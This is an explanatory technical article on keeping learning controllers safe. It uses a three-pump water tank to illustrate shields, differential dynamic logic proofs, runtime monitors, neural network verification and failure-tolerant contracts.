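# Combining formal proof and statistical model checking to optimise learning controllers safely

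## Learning controllers in infrastructure and the two kinds of evidence about them

A learning controller is software that uses experience to improve its rule for running a machine or plant. It may decide how many pumps run at each moment in a water network, or when a battery charges in a microgrid (a small local power network). Because demand for water and power is uncertain, a controller that adapts can find savings on energy that a fixed rule misses. But a controller that learns by trial and error will sometimes choose an action that makes a tank overflow or run dry.

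Engineers can check such a controller in two ways. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the plant can never reach a bad state. Statistical model checking estimates the probability of an outcome from many simulated runs. The approach described here combines the two. Engineers prove which actions are safe, restrict the learner to those actions, and then estimate how well the restricted learner performs.

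Water pumps are a natural test case for learning controllers. In *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023), Patel, Zhou and colleagues try to cut energy use and operating cost while respecting the physical limits of real networks. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (2022) provides a testbed from a working water facility, with a simulator and three years of minute-by-minute records of human-led control. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) studies neural-network controllers for microgrids in an industry-standard power simulator.

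### One tank and three pumps

MathWorks' *Water Distribution System Scheduling Using Reinforcement Learning*, a worked example from the company that makes the modelling tool Simulink, is small enough to check by hand. Up to three pumps lift water from a reservoir into a storage tank, and consumers draw it out again. The water level h follows

A · dh/dt = Q_supply − Q_demand

where A = 40 m² is the area of the tank and both flows are in cubic metres per hour. The maximum level is 7 m, so the tank holds 280 m³. Every 0.2 hours (12 minutes) the controller sets the number of running pumps.

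| Pumps running | Supply (m³/h) | Rise in one step at the lowest demand (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| 1 | 164 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 279 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 344 | 1.7 |

Mean demand follows a daily profile. It is 28 m³/h in the first hours after midnight, climbs to 450 m³/h at seven in the morning and has a second peak of 360 m³/h at six in the evening. Actual demand differs from the mean by a random amount between −25 and +25 m³/h, with every value equally likely. The lowest possible demand is therefore 3 m³/h, and the last column of the table is based on this figure. MathWorks counts energy as the number of pumps running. Each extra pump adds less water than the one before it, so running one pump for a long time uses the least energy to lift a given amount of water.

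The tank is a hybrid system, in which continuous physical change and discrete decisions interact. Its level changes smoothly, while the number of pumps changes in jumps. Simulink represents such a system as a diagram of connected blocks and simulates it. In *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis for Safe and Resilient Intelligent Hybrid Systems*, Blohm, Herber and Remke start from Simulink models because, they note, industry uses Simulink widely to design embedded controllers. Simulation proves nothing about runs that nobody tried, so the diagram must be translated into a formal language before anything can be proved about all runs.

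### What the learner receives, chooses and optimises

In reinforcement learning, a learner learns by trial and reward. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and gets a numerical reward. In the tank example, the observation is only the water level, and the action is the number of pumps, a, from 0 to 3. The reward is −a, with a further −10 whenever the level is within 0.1 m of empty or of the 7 m limit.

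The learner looks for a policy (a rule that maps observations to actions) that maximises the expected return. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. MathWorks sets γ to 0.995, so a penalty one day ahead (120 steps) counts for about 55% as much as the same penalty now. The learner is a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes the level as input and outputs an estimate of the future return for each of the four pump settings. After training, the controller picks the setting with the highest estimate. During training, it sometimes picks a setting at random instead, which is called exploration, because it can only learn what a setting leads to by trying it.

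The usual mathematical model for this kind of problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each transition. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The water level alone is not a full state, because a level of 3 m at two in the morning leads to a very different future from 3 m just before seven. A learner that sees only the level cannot distinguish the two, so it has to keep enough water in reserve for the morning peak at every hour of the day.

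*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) extends the model to plants like this one. In its hybrid Markov decision process, the controller acts at fixed intervals, and between decisions the plant follows a continuous trajectory with random elements. The tank fits that description, with an interval of 12 minutes.

### Why a penalty does not make the learner safe

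The reward discourages overflow, but this does not guarantee that a well-trained learner is safe. Suppose the level is 6.0 m on a quiet night. No penalty applies at that level. If the learner switches on all three pumps, the inflow over the next 12 minutes is enough to raise the level to 7.7 m, but the tank is only 7 m high. The penalty comes only after the overflow, because its warning band is 0.1 m thick and a single decision can move the level by 1.7 m.

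Exploration makes such choices routine. MathWorks keeps the share of random actions at or above 2%. Training runs for 500 episodes of 475 steps, which gives at least 4,750 random pump settings, and about a quarter of them will be "three pumps". These are harmless in a simulator. On a real tank, or with a controller that keeps learning after installation, any of them could be unsafe, depending on the tank level at that moment.

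Exploration can stop after training, but the trade-off in the reward remains. A penalty of 10 equals the reward lost by running one pump for two hours. A policy that runs one fewer pump for one step, at a 5% risk of one penalised step, gains 1 and loses 0.5 on average (ignoring the small discount). So even a perfectly trained learner may take the risk, and a neural network only approximates such a learner. The formula also applies the same penalty of 10 at 6.95 m, where the water is still in the tank, as it does for a spill.

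Brorholt and colleagues found that raising the penalty for unsafe behaviour made learned controllers safer but did not guarantee safety. They tried penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 on several models, including an industrial oil pump that has to keep the volume in an accumulator between two limits. They repeated each training ten times and evaluated every resulting controller on 1,000 simulated runs. The unshielded controllers with the lowest running cost had been trained with low penalties, and they broke the limits. In another of their models, the controller has to keep a ball bouncing, and the learned strategy was still unsafe with a penalty of 1 per hit and 1,000 for a dead ball.

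Penalties can teach a controller to avoid unsafe behaviour. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated delivery drone with a negative reward for collisions. It eventually learned to avoid them and earned about as much reward as a protected drone, but it collided repeatedly while learning. If a controller learned this way on a tank that serves a town, the failures during training would be the problem.

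### Safety, resilience and performance

One difficulty is that a single number, the reward, represents several different requirements. Safety here means that the tank's level stays within its limits, so the tank never runs dry or overflows. Resilience is the ability to keep delivering a specified service, or to degrade and recover in a specified way, when something fails, such as a pump. Performance is meeting demand at low energy cost.

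A way of running the tank's pumps can perform well and still be unsafe. One pump running all day delivers 3,936 m³ against a total demand of 3,720 m³, and uses the least energy per cubic metre. But between six and nine in the morning, demand exceeds that pump's supply by 548 m³. This corresponds to 13.7 m of water in a tank 7 m high, so even a full tank would run dry. These figures use mean demand and treat each hourly value as constant for its hour.

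A controller that uses all three pumps in the morning and starts at six with a level of 4.5 m gets through the peak, with the level falling to about 3.4 m at its lowest. If one pump is out of order, the other two deliver at most 279 m³/h and the tank is empty shortly after eight. The controller stays within the limits as long as its equipment works, but a single failure can interrupt the service.

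### Proof against sampling

The two kinds of evidence differ first in how the model treats uncertainty. MathWorks attaches probabilities to demand. One can instead state only that demand stays within 25 m³/h of its hourly mean. A choice like this, with no probability attached, is called nondeterminism. A proof about such a model has to hold for every sequence of demands in the range, including the one an adversary would pick. Könighofer and colleagues describe the change as turning a Markov decision process into a two-player game, in which the environment chooses its moves instead of drawing them at random. The proof then holds for any distribution of demand within the range, which is useful when nobody has the data to estimate the true one.

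Formal proof is pessimistic because it treats a once-in-a-century event the same as an everyday one. Suppose a simpler model drops the daily profile and allows any demand between 3 and 475 m³/h at any hour. Demand can then stay at its morning peak forever. Three pumps supply only 344 m³/h, so the tank runs dry whatever the controller does, and no proof of the lower limit can exist. Pump failures cause the same difficulty. If the model allows all pumps to fail at any time and for any length of time, no controller is safe, but a model without failures does not describe a real plant.

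Blohm and colleagues criticise proof-based methods in general for losing quantitative information. To make a proof possible, these methods replace the learning component with a simpler description, such as a hybrid contract, which pairs assumptions about the component's inputs with guarantees about its outputs. The description usually leaves out all quantitative information, so the results are imprecise and too pessimistic.

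Sampling takes into account how likely different demands are. MathWorks evaluates its trained learner on 30 simulated runs of four days each, and gives a simple level-based controller the same random demands. The learner's total reward is consistently higher. This is reasonable evidence about average performance but weak evidence about safety, partly because the total mixes pump use with penalties, and mostly because 30 runs are unlikely to include rare events. For example, the probability in this model that demand stays in the top tenth of its range for four hours in a row on a given morning is 1 in 10,000. Thirty runs contain 120 mornings, so the chance of seeing at least one such morning is about 1.2%. Statistical model checking uses far more runs and attaches a stated error and confidence to each estimate, but any finite sample leaves some behaviours unseen. The estimates also depend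 on the assumed demand distribution, so the simulation will not reveal whether real demand varies by more than the assumed ±25.

For the tank, this suggests proving the limits on the level and estimating the energy bill. Pump failures need both a proof that the limits hold during the failures the model allows and an estimate of how often and how badly service suffers. One combination that Blohm and colleagues plan would let the learner optimise through statistical model checking while a shield keeps its choices safe.

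### The shield and its two placements

A shield is a component that either restricts a learning controller to actions judged safe or replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. An action is safe only if the controller can still stay within the limits indefinitely after taking it, whatever the environment does.

For example, suppose the tank's level is 2 m at seven in the morning and demand is at its peak of 475 m³/h. Even with all three pumps on, the level would fall by 3.3 m over the hour, so the tank would run dry. The controller can't prevent this at seven, because the shield should have blocked an action an hour or more earlier.

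Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, work through an example with a smaller tank that holds 100 litres of hot water. Up to 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, between 0 and 1 flow out, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield they compute forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. In those three seconds, an open valve can let in 6 litres while nothing flows out, so a rule that applied only near 100 litres would take effect too late.

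For a model with finitely many states, Könighofer and colleagues describe the calculation as a backward search. It starts from the set of unsafe states and adds every state in which, for each action of the controller, the environment has some reply that leads into the set. It repeats this until nothing new joins. The remaining states form the winning region W, and the shield permits

allowed(s) = { a : every possible next state after action a in state s lies in W }.

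In the MathWorks tank at 6.0 m on a quiet night, the upper limit alone rules out two pumps (7.4 m) and three (7.7 m), which leaves one pump or none.

This check can be made before or after the learner chooses an action. In the first case, the shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions to choose from. In the second, the shield replaces the chosen action if it is not allowed. Alshiekh and colleagues call these preemptive and post-posed shielding, and later papers call them pre-shielding and post-shielding. However, Brorholt and colleagues use "post-shield" for a shield that is switched on only after training, whereas in the original proposal a correcting shield can also work during training.

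The filter leaves the final decision with the learner, but the learning algorithm has to accept a changing list of actions. Several common algorithms have versions that do. The correction works with any learner, even a trained policy that can't be retrained. During training, however, if the learner chooses three pumps and the shield runs one, it is unclear which action should receive the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues consider penalising the rejected action or crediting it with the reward that followed. Under either rule, the final policy may still contain unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay on after learning ends. Könighofer and colleagues advise assigning the reward to the action that the plant carried out.

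Corrections can also worsen performance. In Brorholt and colleagues' cruise-control model, where a car follows another as closely as it can without crashing, the controller with a shield added after training had an average cost of 11,371, while the one trained under the shield had a cost of 6,912, or 39% less. A learner that trains without the shield can come to rely on actions that the shield later blocks. Because the two controllers differ in when the shield was introduced as well as where it was placed, the comparison is better evidence for having the shield on during training than for preferring filters to corrections. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a shield that steps in only at the last moment can also make the system oscillate at the edge of the safe region.

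A shield need not slow learning, though. On the hot-water tank, learners with and without a shield both reached an optimal policy, but the shielded ones did so considerably sooner, presumably because they spent no time on actions that end in a spill.

Sometimes the backward search leaves no safe action, as with the morning peak that never ends. Könighofer and colleagues propose lowering the safety requirement in such cases, where possible. For a water tank, that might mean a lower minimum level or a smaller promised supply while a pump is under repair.

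## Proving that every permitted action is safe

The backward search for a shield needs a finite list of states, but the water level in a tank can be anything between 0 and 7 m. Theorem proving treats the level as a symbol in a formula, so one proof covers every value.

Three pumps cannot keep up with a morning peak that never ends, so safety cannot be proved if the controller sets only the inflow i from the pumps. The controller therefore also sets a limit s on how much water consumers can draw, for instance by throttling an outlet valve. When water is short, it lowers s and some demand goes unmet.

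### Programs with differential equations

Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for proving properties of hybrid systems. An engineer who uses it writes the controller and the plant together as one short program, which may contain differential equations. The tank needs these statements, with semicolons between them to run one after another:

| Statement | Notation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | `c := 0` | Sets c to 0 |
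| Arbitrary assignment | `i := *` | Gives i any value |
| Nondeterministic choice | `a ∪ b` | Runs either a or b |
| Test | `?Q` | Continues only if Q is true |
| Differential equation with a domain | `{h' = f & Q}` | Lets h change at rate f for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |
| Repetition | `(a)*` | Runs a zero or more times |

A safety claim in dL has the form pre → [program] post. It means that if pre is true at the start, post is true in every state the program can reach. In *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements*, Platzer explains that the square brackets mean "after all runs". KeYmaera X is the interactive theorem prover for dL. A person supplies the ideas it cannot find, and it checks every step.

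For a tank that should always hold at least 1 m of water and never more than 7 m, the claim is:

```
(1 ≤ h ≤ 7)  →
[ ( i := *;  s := *;  ?C(h, i, s);
    d := *;  ?(0 ≤ d ≤ s);
    c := 0;  {h' = (i − d)/40, c' = 1 & c ≤ T}
  )* ]  (1 ≤ h ≤ 7)
```

In each pass through the loop, the controller picks any inflow i and supply limit s that satisfy a condition C. Consumers then draw water at any rate d up to s. The clock c starts at zero, and the level changes at (i − d)/40 metres per hour until the next pass. The domain c ≤ T ensures that the controller acts again after at most T hours. The differential equation may stop at any moment before then, so the proof has to cover every state reached between two decisions.

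The inflow here can take any value up to 344 m³/h, the output of three pumps. Writing `i := 0 ∪ i := 164 ∪ i := 279 ∪ i := 344` would restrict it to the four pump settings. A proof for the whole range also covers these four settings.

### The threshold contract

Condition C has to exclude every choice that could take the level out of range before the controller acts again. For the lower limit, the worst case is that consumers draw the full supply s for the whole period. The level then changes by (i − s) · T/40, so C requires

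h + (i − s) · T/40 ≥ 1, which is the same as s ≤ i + 40 · (h − 1)/T.

Suppose the level is 1.5 m, the control period is one hour and the inflow is 15 m³/h. The tank holds 40 · 0.5 = 20 m³ above the minimum, and another 15 m³ arrive during the hour. The controller can therefore permit a supply of up to 35 m³/h. If it permitted 40 m³/h, the level could fall to 0.875 m before the next decision.

For overflow, the worst case is that nobody draws any water:

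h + i · T/40 ≤ 7.

At 1.5 m, with hourly decisions, this limits the inflow to 220 m³/h. C consists of these two inequalities and the ranges 0 ≤ i ≤ 344 and s ≥ 0.

Both inequalities require that the present value plus the worst change possible in one period stay on the safe side of a threshold. The same condition applies to a battery in a microgrid, with stored energy in place of the water level and charging power in place of the flow.

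### Induction over control periods

The loop can run any number of times, so nobody can check the passes one by one. The proof instead uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and that every pass preserves. By induction, it is then true after any number of passes. For the tank, the invariant is 1 ≤ h ≤ 7. It serves the same purpose as the winning region in the backward search, but it is a formula that describes infinitely many states.

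In general, one must show that pre implies the invariant, that a single pass preserves it, and that it implies post. Here all three are the same formula, so only the single pass takes work. Let h₀ be the level at the start of the pass, with 1 ≤ h₀ ≤ 7. While the water flows, i and d are constant, so the level after t hours is

h(t) = h₀ + (i − d) · t/40, for 0 ≤ t ≤ T.

Consumers draw at most s, so the level is at least h₀ + (i − s) · t/40. If i ≥ s, this bound never drops below h₀, which is at least 1. If i < s, the bound falls steadily and is lowest at t = T, where the contract keeps it at 1 or above. For the upper limit, d is at least 0, so h(t) ≤ h₀ + i · T/40 ≤ 7. The level therefore stays within its limits for the whole period, and the next pass starts from a level that satisfies the invariant.

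This guarantee has no time limit. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, contrast it with tools that analyse a neural network and its plant together over a fixed period, usually seconds rather than hours. They also note that dL works for differential equations with no closed-form solution. For these equations, the prover shows that a property continues to hold as the system evolves, without solving the equation.

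If the test `?C` fails, the run ends and cannot violate the safety condition. KeYmaera X would therefore accept the proof even if C excluded every action at some level, leaving a real controller with nothing it was permitted to do. The proof needs a separate check that C always permits at least one action. For this tank the check is easy, because i = 0 and s = 0 satisfy C at every level from 1 to 7 m. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer assumed that an action is always permitted for their basic learning algorithm, and remarked that models without a permitted action in every state are often broken.

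The program above keeps demand constant during each period, whereas real demand changes from minute to minute. A more realistic version lets the loop repeat within a period, with a new demand each time, while the controller chooses only when the clock has reached T:

```
( ( (?(c ≥ T);  i := *;  s := *;  ?C(h, i, s);  c := 0)  ∪  ?(c < T) );
  d := *;  ?(0 ≤ d ≤ s);
  {h' = (i − d)/40, c' = 1 & c ≤ T}
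)*
```

The run starts with c = T and i = s = 0, so the controller decides straight away. But 1 ≤ h ≤ 7 is no longer a sufficient invariant. A pass can now begin in the middle of a period at 1.1 m, with a supply limit that the controller chose earlier, and nothing in that formula rules out a limit that is too high for the time left. The invariant has to include the remaining time r = T − c:

1 ≤ h ≤ 7, h + (i − s) · r/40 ≥ 1 and h + i · r/40 ≤ 7,

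together with the ranges of i, s and c. The contract itself stays the same. In the example with 35 m³/h, half an hour of full demand takes the level from 1.5 to 1.25 m, and another half hour takes it to exactly 1 m. If consumers draw less at any point, the level ends higher.

### The contract in place of the learner

The program replaces the learner with two arbitrary assignments and a test, so it contains no neural network, reward or training. This is how a hybrid contract replaces a component in a proof. The contract assumes that the level is between 1 and 7 m when the controller chooses, and that the controller acts again within T hours. It guarantees C. Since the proof covers every choice that satisfies C, it holds for any policy that obeys the contract, whether fully trained, half trained or random.

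The proof covers only the level, so a policy that keeps the pumps off and the outlet closed satisfies the contract even though it supplies nobody. Similarly, in Fulton and Platzer's example of one car following another, a controller that always widens the gap is safe but inefficient. The learner therefore has to choose well among the permitted actions.

The control period strongly affects how much choice remains. The following table applies C to the tank's four pump settings. The largest supply is calculated with as many pumps running as C permits, and "all demand" means that the limit is above the peak demand of 475 m³/h.

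| Level (m) | Pumps, hourly decisions | Largest supply, hourly decisions (m³/h) | Pumps, decisions every 12 minutes | Largest supply, decisions every 12 minutes (m³/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 or 1 | 184 | 0 to 3 | 444 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 80 | 0 to 3 | all demand |
| 5.5 | 0 | 180 | 0 to 2 | all demand |
| 6.0 | 0 | 200 | 0 or 1 | all demand |

Under the same proof, the learner has more freedom when it makes decisions more often. With hourly decisions, C never permits running two pumps at once, because they would add 279 m³ in an hour and raise the water by almost 7 m if nobody drew any. With decisions every 12 minutes, the learner can run all three pumps at levels up to 5.28 m.

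### From a Simulink diagram to a proof

Engineers who design controllers in Simulink can translate their models into such programs with an open-source tool built by Paula Herber's group at the University of Münster. The group also took part in the proposal to combine proof with statistical model checking. The university's *Service-oriented Abstraction and Verification of Hybrid Simulink Models with Simulink2dL* documents the tool and collects the group's models and proofs.

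The translation dates from 2018 and has covered learning agents since 2021. For a tank, it turns the block that integrates the flows into a differential equation, and the simulation loop into a repetition. An agent becomes a choice made whenever the clock reaches the sampling time, with the contract as a test. MathWorks describes the behaviour of Simulink blocks only informally, so the translator also has to give them a precise meaning. Proving that the translation preserves a diagram's behaviour would require a formal definition of Simulink.

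For large diagrams, the group works in five steps:

1. The designer picks out parts of the system that can stand on their own, which the group calls services, and writes a hybrid contract for each.
2. The tool translates each service into dL.
3. The designer proves in KeYmaera X that each service fulfils its contract.
4. The contracts replace the services in a smaller model of the whole system.
5. The designer proves the safety of that smaller model.

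A proved contract also holds in other systems that use the same service, so the second and third steps need not be repeated there. The group's infusion pump, a medical device that doses a drug, has eight such parts, including the pump, the tank and the power source. Five separate proofs concern the drug concentration in the patient's blood. For another example, a temperature controller, the collection includes a proof that the control service on its own never switches too rapidly. It includes no proof of this property for the complete system without contracts, possibly because undivided models quickly become hard to prove.

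A learning agent cannot go through the third step like an ordinary service because training changes its internals. In the group's 2021 factory model, a learning robot must not collide with other moving robots. The proof that it avoids collisions uses only the robot's contract, and a program running alongside the agent checks that the agent complies with that contract. The group proved the property for two opponents and for six, with one contract per opponent. Adding opponents requires more proofs, but they follow the same lines.

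In 2022 the group turned recurring contracts into templates. One is the threshold pattern derived above. Another combines an upper and a lower threshold to keep a quantity within a range, as in the group's examples of a water tank and a temperature controller. Later additions include a battery in an energy control system. There are also resilience contracts, which account for component failures.

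### Checking the contract while the plant runs

The proof guarantees safety only if the learner obeys C. The ModelPlex method (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) turns the dL claim into a runtime monitor, a condition that the control computer evaluates at each decision. The method derives the monitor from the proved model, with a proof that the monitor is correct. Deriving it this way avoids the errors a programmer might make in rewriting the contract by hand.

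The monitor compares the state before and after the controller acts. With i⁺ and s⁺ for the settings that the learner proposes, the tank's monitor is

0 ≤ i⁺ ≤ 344, s⁺ ≥ 0, h + (i⁺ − s⁺) · T/40 ≥ 1, h + i⁺ · T/40 ≤ 7 and h⁺ = h.

The last condition is there because the control software can change only the settings, not the water level. At 1.5 m, with hourly decisions, the monitor accepts an inflow of 15 with a supply of 35 but rejects the same inflow with a supply of 40. The reasoning about future levels was done beforehand in the proof, so the condition contains no loop or differential equation, and checking it takes a few additions and multiplications.

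If the monitor rejects an action, another action must replace it. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch describes the monitor as a switch to a fallback strategy that is known to be correct. For the tank, closing the outlet and stopping the pumps would be enough, though lowering the supply limit to 35 would serve consumers better.

ModelPlex can also produce a model monitor, which checks the physics as well as the controller. If t hours have passed since the last decision, the new level should satisfy

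h + (i − s) · t/40 ≤ h⁺ ≤ h + i · t/40.

With the settings 15 and 35, the level after half an hour should be between 1.25 and about 1.69 m. A reading of 1.20 m is below this range, so the tank may be leaking or the sensor may be wrong. In either case the proof no longer applies, because the guarantee holds only if the real system fits the model, as Mitsch and Platzer stress. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) makes the model itself adjustable, while *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses several models.

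A monitor can also raise false alarms. Fulton and Platzer explain that this happens when a condition is replaced with a stricter one while deriving the monitor. Every action that the monitor accepts is still safe.

A program based on a correct formula can still be wrong. Müller (2019) points out that dL models use exact real numbers and leave choices open, whereas control software rounds its numbers and makes one definite choice. Rounding could push a supply limit that exactly exhausts the contract slightly beyond it. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) address this gap with a chain of tools that turns a proved model into executable control software and monitors. They use three theorem provers, including KeYmaera X, which they check in one of the other two, and they tried the resulting software on ordinary robot hardware. The main remaining assumption is that the model of the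 environment is accurate, which the monitors check during operation.

### Learning inside a proved set

Fulton and Platzer used both monitors to build a learning algorithm called Justified Speculative Control. At each step, the algorithm checks whether the last change of state fits the model. If it does, the learner picks from the actions that the controller monitor accepts. Otherwise, the learner may pick any action, because the proof no longer shows which ones are safe.

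If the safety claim holds and the environment behaves as modelled, every state that the learner visits during training is provably safe. The proof relies on the loop invariant, which the learner's starting state satisfies and every permitted action preserves. It does not depend on how the learner updates its policy, so it applies to learners that use simple tables as well as those that use deep neural networks.

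The experiment was much simpler than the theorem. A simulated car follows another and can accelerate, brake or keep its relative speed. The learner uses Q-learning with a table that stores an estimated return for every combination of state and action. Fulton and Platzer trained one learner with the monitors and one without. They then tested each policy from all 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable.

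| After 100,000 training steps | With monitors | Without monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 |
| Lost the car ahead | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Followed steadily | 473 | 72 |

The monitored learner never crashed, in training or afterwards, which is consistent with the theorem. It also followed steadily from more than six times as many starting states as the unmonitored learner. However, it lost the car ahead from 96% of starting states. Among the unmonitored learner's runs that did not crash, the share was 97%, so the monitors removed the crashes but hardly changed how well the car drove otherwise. The coarse table of states may be the cause. Fulton and Platzer call the experiments preliminary. This experiment supports the safety theorem well but provides little evidence about how good a policy one can learn inside a proved set.

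### Proving the trained network itself

A monitor has to run as long as the plant does, and it interrupts the learned policy whenever it rejects an action. After training, one can instead try to prove that the network never outputs a forbidden action. For the tank, this means searching for a level between 1 and 7 m at which the network's outputs i and s violate C. If no such level exists, the network satisfies the contract wherever the invariant holds, and the safety proof applies to it without a monitor for the controller.

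Teuber and colleagues proved this step in general. In their notation, a verification tool looks for an input that satisfies

invariant ∧ ¬monitor,

where the monitor is the ModelPlex condition. If the tool shows that there is none, the network with its plant is safe for unlimited time. Levels outside the invariant don't matter, because the plant never reaches them.

The search is difficult for many plants because existing tools for neural networks handle only linear conditions, and the physics often adds squares and products. A car's braking distance, for instance, grows with the square of its speed. Teuber and colleagues' method, Mosaic, encloses each curved boundary between straight pieces, splits the inputs into regions and passes each region to an existing tool. For a network that controls the tank, the existing tools would probably be enough, because the tank's contract is linear once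 T is fixed.

If the tool finds a violation, it may be real or may come from the approximation. To tell which, Mosaic relies on the fact that a network built from ReLUs, units that output either zero or their input, is linear in a small enough region. An exact solver can therefore replace the network with a linear function in that region and check the original curved condition. Mosaic thus reports a violation if and only if one exists.

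The main test covered eight networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, one for each possible previous piece of advice. Each network has six layers of 45 ReLUs. When the other aircraft was in level flight, two of the networks were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe. In one case, the pilot was told to climb and then to descend, which led to a near-collision six seconds later. Listing all the unsafe regions took about 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network. When the other aircraft could also climb or descend, a partial search found unsafe advice even from the two networks proved safe for level flight.

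In another experiment, Teuber and colleagues tried to prove the safety of a network that steered a simulated airship in wind. The network performed very well on average, and they discovered only through verification that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space. The failures required unlikely gusts.

Both methods rely on the same contract and plant model, but they suit different stages. A monitor works with a learner of any size, even during training, when the policy keeps changing. A proof of the network holds only for one fixed set of weights, so further training invalidates it. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLUs. They identify another bottleneck: few available networks are safe for unlimited time. Most learned controllers will therefore still need a monitor, although Mitsch suggests using the list of unsafe regions to limit where it has to intervene.

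### Conservatism and manual work

Mitsch objects to proof-based shields in general because they confine optimisation to options that engineers have already thought of and verified. If the contract excludes an efficient and harmless action, learning will never reveal that it is harmless.

For the tank, the contract C forbids only actions that can be unsafe in the model. If an action violates the lower inequality, the level will fall below 1 m before the next decision when consumers draw the full supply. If it violates the upper one, the tank will overflow when nobody draws water. C is therefore the largest set of safe actions in this model, and any excess caution comes from the model's assumptions. For example, the model allows for zero demand at seven in the morning, which is unrealistic for a town. If demand at that hour is at least 425 m³/h, as in the MathWorks profile, and the outlet is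 fully open, the level falls even with all three pumps on, so they cannot cause an overflow. With hourly decisions, C still forbids the second and third pump. A contract that assumed this minimum demand could permit all three with the outlet fully open, provided the tank starts the hour at about 4.3 m or more, which keeps it above its lower limit. But the proof would then depend on the assumed minimum, and it might not hold on a public holiday, when people may start using water later in the morning.

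For more complicated plants, an engineer may write a stricter contract than necessary just to complete the proof. Mitsch addresses this with control envelope synthesis, in which a program computes the conditions under which an action is safe and aims to make that set of conditions as large as possible, so the engineer no longer decides how cautious the contract is.

Another reply concerns how often the monitor has to step in. Mitsch proposes to turn the monitor into a number, the safety margin, and add it to the reward. For the tank, the margin is the smaller of

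h + (i − s) · T/40 − 1 and 7 − h − i · T/40.

In the earlier case of a tank at 6.0 m on a quiet night, switching on all three pumps for 12 minutes has a margin of −0.72 m. The learner therefore gets the warning when it chooses the action, without having to spill any water, and should propose fewer forbidden actions as a result. The idea is plausible, but Mitsch only sketches the whole framework and reports no experiment with it.

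The manual work is harder to reduce. KeYmaera X can do the arithmetic for the tank, but a person has to find the invariant, and even a small extension to allow changing demand required a new invariant that includes the remaining time. Much of the research above aims to reduce this work. Translation removes the need to write the program by hand, contracts divide a large proof into small ones, and the 2022 templates include guidance on deriving the invariant from the contract. These help most when a new plant resembles an old one.

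None of them supplies the numbers in the model. Suppose someone enters 40 m² for a tank whose area is really 35 m². At a level of 1.5 m, the contract still permits a supply of 35 m³/h with an inflow of 15 m³/h, and KeYmaera X still accepts the proof. The real level could fall to 0.93 m within the hour. A model monitor would detect the error after half an hour of full demand, when the level is 1.21 m and the model allows no less than 1.25 m.

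## Proving safety when components fail

The threshold contract assumes that the pump delivers whatever inflow the controller requests, but a real pump may stop. To include this in the proof, an engineer adds one more choice to the program. After the controller has set the inflow i, the pump either delivers it or delivers nothing. With q for the inflow that actually reaches the tank, one pass through the loop becomes

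```
i := *;  s := *;  ?F(h, i, s);
( q := i  ∪  q := 0 );
d := *;  ?(0 ≤ d ≤ s);
c := 0;  {h' = (q − d)/40, c' = 1 & c ≤ T}
```

The choice between the two inflows has no assigned probability, so the engineer does not need to know the failure rate. The proof must hold for every sequence of working and failed periods, including one in which the pump never works again.

The contract F has to be stricter than C. For the lower limit, the worst case is now that the pump stops for the whole period while consumers draw the full supply:

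h − s · T/40 ≥ 1, which is the same as s ≤ 40 · (h − 1)/T.

In the earlier example, with a level of 1.5 m, hourly decisions and an inflow of 15 m³/h, the permitted supply falls from 35 to 20 m³/h because the 15 m³ that the pump should bring during the hour no longer count. The condition against overflow, h + i · T/40 ≤ 7, stays the same because the pump may still work.

The proof by induction stays almost the same. After t hours the level is at least h₀ − s · t/40, and F keeps this bound at 1 m or above until the next decision. The bound also holds if the pump delivers only part of the requested flow, or stops and restarts within the hour.

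### What the caution costs

The lower supply limit applies all the time, even while the pump is working, so consumers lose as much supply if the pump stops once in ten years as they would if it stopped every day.

In the small example, guarding against a failure reduces the water consumers get by a fixed amount. Suppose the pump keeps working and consumers draw all they are allowed. Under C, they get 35 m³ in the first hour and the level falls to 1 m. Under F, they get 20 m³ and the level falls to 1.375 m. After that, they get the 15 m³/h that the pump brings under either one. The difference of 15 m³, one period's inflow, stays in the tank as a reserve for as long as a failure remains possible.

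The largest permitted supply also depends on which failures the model allows. If the engineer of the MathWorks tank assumes that at most one of three running pumps can stop, she can still base the contract on the 279 m³/h from the other two. If the pumps share a power supply, they can all stop at once, and she cannot base the contract on any inflow. The table gives the largest permitted supply with decisions every 12 minutes. "All demand" again means a limit above the peak of 475 m³/h.

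| Level (m) | No failures (m³/h) | One pump may stop (m³/h) | All pumps may stop (m³/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 444 | 379 | 100 |
| 2.0 | all demand | all demand | 200 |
| 3.0 | all demand | all demand | 400 |
| 3.5 | all demand | all demand | all demand |

When the tank level is above about 3.4 m, even the most cautious model does not restrict the supply, so a learner can avoid the restriction by keeping the tank fuller. That may use more energy when power is expensive.

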